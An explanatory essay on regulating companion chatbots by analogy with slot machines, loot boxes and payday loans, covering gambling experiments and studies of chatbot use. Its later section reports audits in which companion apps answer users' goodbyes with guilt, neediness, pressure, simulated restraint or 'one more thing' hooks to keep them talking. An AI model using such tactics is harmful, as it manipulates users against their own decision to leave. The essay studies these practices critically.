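# What the Regulation of Slot Machines, Loot Boxes and Payday Loans Teaches about Companion Chatbots

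## The four products and how each earns from repeated use

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI designed or used to sustain a friendship, romance or other continuing relationship. Apps such as Character.AI and Replika are built for this, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT the same way. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* lists the human-like traits that mark a companion, which speaks in a human voice, has a memory, and expresses needs and desires. Since 2025, American lawmakers have been writing rules for these products.

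Critics of companion chatbots often compare them with products that regulators already know, chiefly gambling machines, loot boxes and payday loans. They base the comparison on how the sellers make money. Sellers of all four products depend on the same customers coming back, and critics argue that they design the products to make this happen, at the expense of the people least able to resist.

### A session with each product

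A gambling machine is a slot machine or similar electronic device, in a venue or online, that takes repeated bets on random outcomes. The player loads money, picks a stake and presses a button. A random number generator settles the result, and the spinning reels only display it. A few seconds later the player can press again. Most spins lose, and a few pay a lot. The odds leave the operator an average share of everything staked, so its income rises, on average, with every spin. If a machine pays back 92% of stakes over the long run, someone who bets $1 a spin, 600 times an hour, stakes $600 in that hour and loses $48 on average. That player may have started with only $50, since small wins can be staked again.

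A loot box is a video game item that players buy with money or in-game currency, and whose contents the software picks at random. The game is often free. A player who wants a particular character or weapon buys a box, watches an animation, and usually gets something else. If a box costs $2.50 and the wanted item turns up in 1% of boxes, a player needs 100 boxes on average, or $250. About 37% of players who buy 100 boxes will still not have the item. Another copy of a digital item costs the publisher almost nothing, so nearly all the price of each additional box is profit.

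A payday loan is a small, short, high-cost loan, usually due on the borrower's next payday. British regulators call it high-cost short-term credit. On a two-week loan of $300 with a fee of $15 per $100, the borrower owes $345 on payday. Where the law allows it, a borrower who cannot spare that much can pay only the $45 fee and renew the loan for another two weeks. After ten weeks of renewals, the borrower has paid $225 in fees and still owes the original $300. The lender earns a fee at each renewal without lending any new money, so a customer who keeps renewing is more profitable than one who repays on time.

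A new user of a companion chatbot picks a ready-made character, or describes one, and starts typing. The bot replies within seconds at any hour and can refer back to what the user typed on earlier days. It may also write first. Character.AI has a feature that lets its bots start conversations, with an email to alert the user, as Iyer (2025) notes in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*. Many bots send messages saying they are sad or bored when the user stays away, according to Demanuele and Arai in *AI companions*. *AI companions* also cites early reports that active users of Character.AI average two hours a day on it. In 2025, Character.AI showed users who were deleting their accounts a dialogue box warning that they would lose "the love that we shared", as Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*.

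A companion chatbot company typically earns from a monthly subscription, and some apps also sell extras or carry advertising. Conversations are also valuable for training the company's models. But on a flat subscription, an extra hour of talk brings in no extra money and uses computing power that the company has to pay for. If heavy use is profitable, it is because attached users don't cancel. Revenue therefore depends less directly on use than it does for a slot machine operator.

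### Three design features

Critics say all four products offer unpredictable rewards, remove friction, and target vulnerable customers. The comparison fits well in some respects and poorly in others.

Psychologists call a reward variable-ratio when it comes after an unpredictable number of actions. Slot machines are the textbook example, and loot boxes work the same way, with purchases in place of spins. A payday loan has no random reward. The borrower knows the sum, the fee and the date in advance, so something other than the hope of a prize brings borrowers back. Chatbots fall somewhere in between. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same message can draw a dull reply or a moving one, and many apps let the user ask for another version. But every message gets some reply, and the user stakes no money on it, so a bad one wastes only a few seconds. A slot machine player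 who loses money may keep playing to win it back, and conversation has no obvious equivalent.

Friction means any step, delay or cost that gives a user a chance to stop. Where the law permits it, autoplay lets a gambling machine run without a press of the button. A stored card lets a player buy the next loot box with a single tap. Online lenders approve loans in minutes and can collect repayment straight from a bank account. Companion chatbots had less friction to remove because they are always available, and when a bot writes first, the user doesn't even have to decide to start a conversation. Of the three features, low friction fits all four products best. Companies can also make it harder to leave, which is a different practice with a similar result. *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, a 404 Media article, describes the work of researchers who want chatbot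 companies to make deletion easy and to stop using guilt when people try to end a conversation.

"Targeting" can mean that a seller seeks out vulnerable customers or that its product attracts them. Payday loans attract them by nature, because people with savings rarely need a two-week loan at $15 per $100. Gambling machines draw people who already have trouble controlling their gambling, and loot boxes are sold inside games that children play. Companion chatbots probably attract lonely people and adolescents. Shen and colleagues also found 22 accounts of heavy role-play in which the user described a history of maladaptive daydreaming, fantasy so absorbing that it interferes with daily life. None of this establishes that a company sought these people out, which would take evidence from marketing or from customer accounts.

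### Where the comparison came from

In August 2024, Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab published an early warning about AI companions in MIT Technology Review, *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*. They argued that human writers and performers could supply only so much material for earlier media, whereas generative AI can produce it endlessly and tailor it to each user. They expected the commercial incentives behind social media to produce companions that offer "hedonism as a service". As models for regulation, they cited cigarette warnings and a tax on engagement, which could fund parks and art centers much as state lotteries have funded schools. They did not compare chatbots with slot machines, loot boxes or payday loans.

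In April 2025, M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon made an explicit comparison with slot machines after examining the interfaces of eight popular chatbots. In Iyer's summary, they likened the unpredictability of the replies to a slot machine's uncertain reward, and the word-by-word display of text to its graphics. They drew on existing neuroscience and did not measure how users responded. A similar concern appeared in a New York bill, A6767, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals". *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, likened such rewards to loot boxes, but also pointed out that people had voiced the same fears of addiction about television and video games.

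Shen and Yoon's later work with colleagues complicates the comparison with slot machines. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon*, they coded 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive chatbot use. The common theme was that users could get exactly what they wanted with minimal effort. This is close to Mahari and Pataranutaporn's account and nearly the opposite of an unpredictable reward. If people return because the bot reliably gives them what they ask for, a ban on random rewards would not address the cause, and rules that put some effort back into using the bot would come closer.

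The word "addiction" is still disputed. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. But the team searched specifically for posts about addiction, so these shares can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among all users. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some critics see too little evidence of real impairment. For most purposes, "emotional dependence" is a better, narrower term. It means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life.

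### How many people use companions

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30. Only 4% said they used them for companionship.

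Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, produced a much larger number, classing 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". Its definition includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Within that group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. A fifth of 27% is about 5% of online adults, so the two surveys roughly agree on the narrow question.

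In the Elon survey, 83% of these people had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* counted hundreds of recently launched specialist apps and put Character.AI at 20 million monthly users. Still, a law that covered only apps sold as companions would leave out the products that most people in the Elon group use.

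Young people report more companion use. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Companion users were lonelier than non-users, but the survey cannot show whether loneliness led to the use or the use led to loneliness. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), which covered Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, though it counted chatbots and companions together. Only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the platform they could not live without. These figures are low for a product that critics compare to a slot machine, and they suggest that any serious dependence is concentrated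 in a minority.

### What a regulator can change

Rules for these products can be compared using a simple model in which harm grows with the price per use, the number of uses per hour, the hours of use, and the share of users who are vulnerable. The slot machine above takes an average of 8 cents from each $1 spin, so at 600 spins an hour the expected loss is $48 for each hour of play. For a payday loan, the price is the fee, and renewals per year replace uses per hour. One more message to a companion chatbot is often free, but it takes the user's time, and any harm falls on sleep, schoolwork and other relationships. Price caps would therefore do little to reduce harm from companions, for which hours of use matter most.

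The frame is crude. Its terms affect one another; for example, a slower machine might keep some players playing longer. It leaves out benefits, though about half of the Elon group agreed that talking to AI made them feel better when stressed. It also leaves out harm from content, since a single dangerous reply can harm a suicidal user regardless of how many hours they spend with the chatbot.

Regulators have eight main tools, and each acts chiefly on one part of the frame.

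| Tool | What it does | What it mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Requires information, such as odds, costs or "this is an AI", and leaves the product unchanged | Hours of use, if users respond |
| Hard limit | Fixes what the product may do or charge, such as a maximum stake, a minimum spin time or a price cap | Price per use or uses per hour |
| Pre-commitment | Has users set a limit on money or time before they start | Hours of use |
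| Self-exclusion | Lets people have themselves barred through a register | Share of vulnerable users |
| Age limit | Keeps out customers below a set age | Share of vulnerable users |
| Ban | Forbids a product or a feature outright | Hours of use |
| Licensing and testing | Makes sellers meet technical standards before release | Uses per hour, where the standards cover speed |
| Duty of care | Obliges sellers to look for signs of harm and act on them | Share of vulnerable users |

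Proposals for companions already draw on most of this list. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, suggests a duty of loyalty that would require providers to detect emergencies and prevent harmful dependence, according to *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companion* (Tech Policy Press). Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) favors approval before release. It argues that a company that makes its companion less addictive will lose users to rivals that do not, so only a rule that binds all of them would work.

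Sellers and users can both get around a rule. Sellers can change a product or its licence so that the product no longer meets the legal definition, which is called reclassification. Users can switch to a substitute, which is called displacement. For someone who loses access to a companion app, the nearest substitute may be the general assistant already on their phone.

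## Laboratory experiments on unpredictable rewards, near misses and speed of play

Critics who liken chatbots to slot machines rely, often indirectly, on laboratory work that began with pigeons. Later experiments used people and real gambling machines, and the evidence is much stronger for some features of these machines than for others.

### Reinforcement schedules

*Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) draws on about 70,000 hours of recordings, in which animals responded roughly 250 million times. Typically, a hungry pigeon in a box pecked a disk that could release grain. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which pecks produce grain. Ferster and Skinner used no statistics, because changing the schedule altered the birds' behaviour so much that the effect was visible in the recorded curves.

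Under the simplest rule, every peck brings food. Once the food stops, the pecking soon fades, a process psychologists call extinction. A fixed-ratio schedule gives food after a set number of pecks, such as 210. The bird pecks fast until it gets the food, pauses, and starts again. A variable-ratio schedule keeps the average at 210 but varies the number at random, so any peck might bring food. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957), Skinner called this schedule "the heart of all gambling devices". He wrote that it produces a very high rate of activity for little net return, and that animals will even work at a loss. Slot machines use a similar schedule in which every spin has the same chance of winning, so a player who has just lost ten times is no nearer to a win.

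Intermittent rewards also slow extinction. A bird that has always been fed after every peck can tell at once that something has changed, while a bird used to long dry spells can't easily tell the end of the food from another dry spell. One of Skinner's pigeons pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours after he disconnected the feeder, or more than four times a second. But that pigeon had been on a fixed ratio, with food after every 900 pecks, so its rewards had been rare but regular. Extreme persistence therefore doesn't require randomness, and an experiment on chatbots would have to separate the effect of scarce rewards from that of unpredictable ones.

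Some of this carries over to people. In an experiment described below, many students made more than 100 further plays after the wins had stopped, though every play cost them money. Other parts carry over less well, because experimenters keep pigeons hungry in a box with little else to do, and pecking takes only effort. A gambler spends money, can walk out, and arrives with beliefs about luck and jackpots. Skinner used the pathological gambler to illustrate the variable-ratio schedule, but his article reports no experiment on gamblers.

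### Losses disguised as wins

Modern slot machines let a player bet on many lines at once, and a winning line may pay back less than the total bet. Someone who bets 75 credits and gets 25 back has lost 50, but the machine still flashes the matching symbols and plays its winning sounds. In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) calculated how often these disguised losses happen in Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a commercial game with 259,440,000 possible outcomes. A player who bets on one line wins on 5.1% of spins and never has a disguised loss. With all 15 lines in play, 14.2% of spins are real wins and 18.4% are disguised losses. The winning sounds then follow about one spin in three, and on more than half of those spins the player has lost money. Players tend to bet on as many lines as they can, according to *Losses Disguised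 as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*.

Dixon's team then asked students who had not played casino slots in the past year to play the real machine for two 15-minute sessions at $3.75 a spin. Electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweat and is a standard sign of arousal. In the 40 students with usable readings, conductance rose about as much after disguised losses as after wins, and less after plain losses. Heart rate, however, slowed most after real wins, with no similar slowing after disguised losses. The students gambled with $200 supplied by the researchers and could take home at most $30. Because the playing time and bet were fixed, the experiment could not test whether the sounds would have kept them playing longer.

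A later experiment measured behaviour more directly. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds...*, replaced the winning sound that accompanies disguised losses with a negative one. The time players took to start their next spin then became more like the time they take after an ordinary loss. The winning sound evidently causes part of the confusion, and a regulator can change it without changing the odds. Britain did so in 2021, when its design rules for online slots banned the celebration of such losses. But a change in the pause between spins doesn't show that players would play for fewer hours or lose less money.

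The experiments on loot boxes have similar limits. In *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses*, players watched videos of boxes opening in the game Overwatch. Rarer items gave them more arousal and pleasure and a stronger urge to open another box, and a second experiment supported this with physiological measures. But the videos differed in the value of the prize, and a player might be just as excited by a rare item bought outright at a known price, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of randomness itself.

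### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. In a game of skill, coming close is useful information, since a basketball player whose throws land nearer the hoop is probably improving. But a near miss on a slot machine doesn't help predict the next spin. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage people to play and cost the machine's owner nothing. Manufacturers can also make them more common than they would be by chance. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, explains that the software behind many machines favours symbols next to the jackpot symbol on certain reels.

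In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues built a simple machine with two reels of six pictures. On some trials the participant chose a picture on the left reel, and on others the computer did. If the right reel stopped on the same picture, which happened on one trial in six, the participant won 50 pence. On two trials in six it stopped one place away, a near miss. Forty volunteers rated near misses as less pleasant than other losses, but said near misses made them want to continue more if they had chosen the picture themselves. In a separate group of 15 people in a brain scanner, near misses activated parts of the ventral striatum and insula that also responded to wins.

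Players disliked the near misses but wanted to continue anyway. Clark's team suggest that players take a near miss as a sign that their skill is improving, which would explain why it mattered whether they made the choice themselves. However, the experiment measured only players' stated wish to continue and did not let them choose whether to keep playing or leave.

Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the experiments that measured persistence and found them surprisingly weak. In the most cited, Kassinove and Schare gave groups of players near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then removed wins and near misses. The groups played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins, respectively. In every group the standard deviation was larger than the average, which suggests that a few players who kept going much longer than the rest could have produced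 the peak at 30%. Ghezzi and colleagues tried to replicate the work in three experiments, but only one found an effect of near-miss frequency, and in that experiment the most effective rate was 66%.

Another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, has a different flaw. Players who continued to see near misses played longer after the wins stopped. But in the training phase, a near miss had come just before each of the 9 wins, and there were only 12 near misses in all, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. Players therefore had good reason to continue, unlike players of an ordinary slot machine, where a near miss doesn't make a win on the next spin more likely.

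In their own tests, Pisklak and colleagues trained eight pigeons on a task with three lights, then stopped the food and replaced the wins with either near misses or a less win-like pattern of lights. The birds averaged 613 pecks with near misses and 784 without. In a version with different colours, the averages were 678 with near misses and 573 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The team then adapted the task for 296 students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on one play in five until the wins stopped. Of these, 178 kept playing after that point, and near misses made no significant difference to how long they continued.

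These null results are also inconclusive. The student experiment provided only weak evidence against an effect, since its data were about 2.4 times as likely if near misses had no effect as if they had one. A further experiment with pigeons cast doubt on the method. The birds had learned to associate a colour with food so strongly that they pecked at it almost every time and ignored the other colour. When the food stopped, they persisted no longer if that colour appeared on 80% of trials than if it appeared on 20%. If a signal that strong doesn't prolong play in this kind of test, the test probably can't detect a near-miss effect, and the older positive results from similar tests deserve less trust too.

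Near misses may also affect species differently. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that pigeons tend to avoid an option with near misses, while people are said to prefer machines that have more of them. Near misses affect how people feel and how their brains respond, but nobody has yet reliably shown that they make people gamble for longer. The older claim is still repeated, for example in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, which treats the 30% figure as established.

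### Stake limits and slower reels

The direct effect of a maximum bet or a minimum spin time on losses can be calculated. The machines in a Sydney experiment kept an average of 12.5% of stakes, so a player betting $10 every 3.5 seconds would lose about $1,290 an hour on average. Slowing the reels to 5 seconds would lower this to $900, and cutting the maximum bet to $1 instead would lower it to about $130. This calculation doesn't show how many people play near these maximums, or whether they respond to a limit by playing for longer.

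*Structural Changes to Electronic Gaming Machines as Effective Harm Minimization Strategies* (Sharpe, Walker and colleagues, 2005) tested this in seven hotels and four clubs in New South Wales. A manufacturer altered otherwise identical machines to cover every combination of three changes: a $1 maximum bet instead of $10, a 5-second spin instead of 3.5 seconds, and no banknotes above $20 accepted. Research assistants watched 779 people play with their own money. The comparison between machines used the 210 who had played at least two of them.

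| Difference from machines without the change | $1 maximum bet | 5-second spin | No notes above $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent gambling | 4.6 minutes less | 2.7 minutes more | 1.5 minutes less |
| Number of bets | 11.7 fewer | 6.7 more | 0.6 fewer |
| Net loss | $5.19 less | $2.32 less | $4.58 less |

Only the differences in the first column were statistically significant. People also smoked and drank less at the machines with the lower maximum bet. Sharpe and colleagues compared nine outcomes for each of the three changes, and one or two of these 27 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance. Five were, all for the maximum bet, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the five outcomes are related.

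Why the limit had this effect is less clear. Only 3.5% of players routinely bet more than $1 (7.5% of problem gamblers and 2.3% of the rest). For this group to account for the whole $5.19, each member would have had to lose about $150 less. That's possible at up to $10 a spin, but a simpler explanation is that heavy bettors avoided the $1 machines, since people chose where to sit and every venue had a machine with a $10 maximum close by. Average losses on the $1 machines would then fall without anyone losing less overall. Sharpe and colleagues thought this unlikely because similar numbers of people played each type of machine, but the two groups could still have contained different kinds of player. The team accepted that only a test in a venue where every machine had the limit could settle the question.

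The banknote result depends on which data one uses. *The Assessment of the Impact of the Reconfiguration on Electronic Gaming Machines* (Blaszczynski, Sharpe and Walker, 2001), the longer report on the same project, also examined machine revenue. Refusing large notes cut a machine's revenue by 42%, more than either of the other changes. The researchers still judged it a poor way to reduce harm, since they saw no change in how problem gamblers played and anyone could get a $50 note changed. But a machine's revenue is what its players lose, so people lost much less on those machines. It is unclear whether they lost the money on others nearby instead. The gambling industry paid for the research, though its agreement with the university left the researchers in control of the data. Two hotels withdrew after five days, mainly because of lost revenue.

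The 5-second spin had little scope to slow play, because only 11.6% of the people observed averaged less than five seconds a bet. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling on Psychological and Behavioural Factors* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed 11 studies, nine of them experiments. Several used faster games or larger differences in speed. Players generally found faster games more exciting, but the effects on behaviour were less consistent, as five of the laboratory experiments show.

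| Players | Seconds per game | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|
| 24 gamblers, Australia | 3.5 or 5 | More games at the faster speed, no difference in money spent |
| 43 people without gambling problems, Canada | 5 or 15 | More games at the faster speed, no difference in time or money spent |
| 15 pathological and 15 non-problem gamblers, Denmark | 2 or 3 | At 2 seconds, 9 pathological gamblers and 1 other played until told to stop; at 3 seconds, 6 and 3 |
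| 10 problem gamblers in treatment, Spain | 2 or 10 | 56 games at the faster speed, 39 at the slower |
| 62 students, Norway | 0.4, 1.7 or 3 | No overall difference in bet size, but at-risk players bet more than others at 0.4 seconds |

The Danish result, by Linnet and colleagues, gives campaigners for slower games only limited support, because the difference between the two speeds comes down to three pathological gamblers out of 15. In the Spanish experiment, by Chóliz, 56 fast games take less than two minutes and 39 slow ones take six and a half, counting only the programmed delay. People therefore made 30% fewer bets on the slower machine but played for more than three times as long. Blaszczynski and colleagues also worried that slower reels might lengthen sessions. Fewer bets may justify longer sessions in gambling, but users of a companion chatbot mainly lose time, so slower replies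 could do more harm than good.

### Small stakes and student players

Apart from those in the Sydney project, participants in most of the experiments with detailed results risked little of their own money. The students in Pisklak's experiment could earn at most 9.50 Canadian dollars, and 40% left before the wins stopped, although the game was still paying them 3 cents a play on average. Chasing losses is central to problem gambling, and people who have lost none of their own money have few losses to chase. Experiments with small stakes therefore probably understate how long gamblers persist. For the same reason, a null result from students is weak evidence about people with a gambling problem.

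In the Sydney field experiment, players risked their own money, but they knew that someone was watching, and the heaviest regular gamblers seemed reluctant to take part. Too few problem gamblers played several machines for the team to analyse that group separately. The $1 limit has the best support of any feature tested here, but no one has directly measured its effect on the people it would be meant to protect.

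### How to test a chatbot

In a companion chatbot, the quality of the replies is the variable reward. A fair test would keep average quality constant and change only how unpredictable it is. Adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, would not be enough, because a higher temperature can also make replies worse.

Researchers could instead have the model write several candidate replies to each message. A scoring program, tuned to the user's ratings from the first week, would score each candidate from 0 to 10. The software would then pick one to send based on the user's randomly assigned group.

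| Group | Quality of the replies sent | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always about 6 | 6 |
| Unpredictable | 10 with a one-in-five chance each time, otherwise 5 | 6 |
| Regular | 10 on every fifth message, otherwise 5, with a visible countdown | 6 |
| Steady and better | Always about 8 | 8 |

If unpredictability matters in itself, the unpredictable group should use the chatbot more than the steady and regular groups. That would support a rule like New York's proposed ban on rewards at unpredictable intervals. If the unpredictable and regular groups both use it more than the steady group, and by the same amount, occasional excellent replies are enough to increase use and randomness adds nothing. If only the group with better replies uses it more, reliable quality is what brings people back, as the Reddit posts collected by Shen and colleagues suggested.

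The experiment should mainly measure behaviour, namely hours of use, days on which people return, and failed attempts to stop. In a final week, every group could receive replies of quality 5, to see who keeps using the app once the best replies stop. Researchers could also ask users how much money they would want in exchange for a week without the app. The chatbot should not start conversations during the experiment, because messages that arrive at unpredictable times reward waiting and checking, which is a different reward schedule.

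Keeping the averages equal would be difficult. One brilliant reply can change the rest of a conversation, so researchers would need to rescore the replies after each session and correct any drift. A reply rated 10 may also be worth more than twice as much to the user as one rated 5. In that case, the group receiving replies of unpredictable quality would be getting a better product. A second experiment with a narrower spread of scores would help reveal this.

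The groups would also need to be much larger than those in the slot machine laboratories. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs about 400 people in each, or 1,600 for all four, which is a small number for an app with millions of users. The groups should include people who already use a companion heavily, since new users may never become attached to one. Messages that suggest a risk of self-harm would have to bypass the scheme in every group and get the safest reply available.

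## Experiments on companion chatbots

Researchers have tested how people respond when a chatbot resists a goodbye or when it courts or flatters them, and whether weeks of conversation relieve loneliness. None of the trials below compared steady replies with unpredictable ones of the same average quality, as the experiment outlined in the previous section would. The claim that chatbots reward their users the way slot machines do is therefore still based on a classification of interfaces.

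### The "dark addiction patterns"

That classification comes from Shen and Yoon's *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), also the source of the slot machine comparison described earlier. The paper covers Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika. Iyer lists its four patterns: unpredictable replies, the gradual display of text, notifications, and empathetic and agreeable replies. Text appears word by word on five of the eight services and fades in on two.

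Inspecting a chatbot can show that it has a feature, but not that the feature makes anyone stay longer. The word-by-word display could also have a practical purpose, since a language model produces its text a piece at a time and showing each piece immediately saves the user a wait. A company could test whether the display makes users stay longer by switching it off for a random half of them. Of the four patterns, the experiments below directly test only agreeable replies.

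### How apps reply to a goodbye

The tactic with the most detailed evidence is used at the end of a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share was over half in very long conversations.

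The team then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to keep the user in the conversation. They found them in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. They found none in the replies from Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation.

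The readers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and two later experiments tested five of these tactics. The table combines the results. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies contained more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the goodbye | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
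| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | The bot "grabs" the user's arm and forbids the exit | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The bot carries on with the earlier topic | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
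| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 46 |

The audit used new accounts or fresh conversations, so these replies were the apps' default behaviour and not adaptations to a particular user. It is less clear who is responsible for them. On Character.AI, users create the characters, so a possessive character may try to stop someone leaving because its creator wanted it to. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from a developer's instructions or emerge from training. Menus are easier to attribute, because an app doesn't need a language model to generate its buttons. 404 Media describes an app called Cute AI that asks departing users to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

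### Why people stayed

In the first of these experiments, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The software then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, raising the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.6.

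The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is so large because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The largest effect on time was 82 seconds. Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave. The team read 250 chats in which the participant wrote back after a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were going, and in 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. One participant, after Jessie "grabbed" them by the arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

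Participants also rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's farewell. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the longer stay after "one more thing". Anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not for extra time, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. But participants gave these ratings after the chat had ended, and the experimenters could not assign emotions at random, so this analysis is weaker evidence than the result on length of stay.

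Another experiment, with 1,160 people, more firmly supports curiosity as the explanation. It compared the "one more thing" tactic with a neutral farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The tactic raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after the shorter chat, so it doesn't depend on the user being attached to the chatbot.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Ratings were much higher after neediness, pressure or restraint than after a neutral goodbye, but not after "You're leaving already?" or "one more thing". The most effective tactic therefore did not measurably increase people's stated likelihood of quitting, and a company that dropped only the tactics its customers resented would keep it. These ratings are intentions about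 an imaginary app, though, and no one has published how often real users quit after such messages.

The five tested tactics kept people in the conversation an average of about 40 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did, weighted by how often the apps used each tactic. If 12% to 23% of conversations contain a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, the tactics lengthen the average conversation by two to three seconds. The true figure could be higher for lonely or attached users, whom the experiments did not study separately, and for apps that keep pleading with users to stay. Even so, a ban on these replies would mainly protect a person's decision to leave, and would probably do little to reduce the two hours a day that active users of Character.AI reportedly spend there.

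### Four weeks of daily use

Longer trials can measure changes that build up over time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open topics. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that participants received $100 for completing the study.

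People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after adjustment for their starting scores. This is the trial's most quoted result, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. A participant who was having a bad month might have both talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier. Loneliness across all participants fell slightly, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the end of a holiday could explain the drop.

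The random comparisons showed small differences. At equal use, people given an expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale than people who typed, although critics might expect that voice to create the most dependence. Those assigned personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who chose their own, though they were slightly lonelier. People talked for 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. Because the voice itself affected use, adjusting for use can distort the comparison. The voice advantage also shrank or disappeared among heavy users. Dependence was very low to begin with, at 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so this trial provides little evidence about people who are already attached to a companion.

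Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot's friendliness more precisely. The team, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found a direction in the internal activity of Meta's Llama model that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and interest in the user. They added or subtracted this direction to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to effusive. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

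Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. In severe addictions, people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the model was, as a measure of liking. The main measure of wanting was "separation distress", a weekly rating of how sad they felt when conversations ended.

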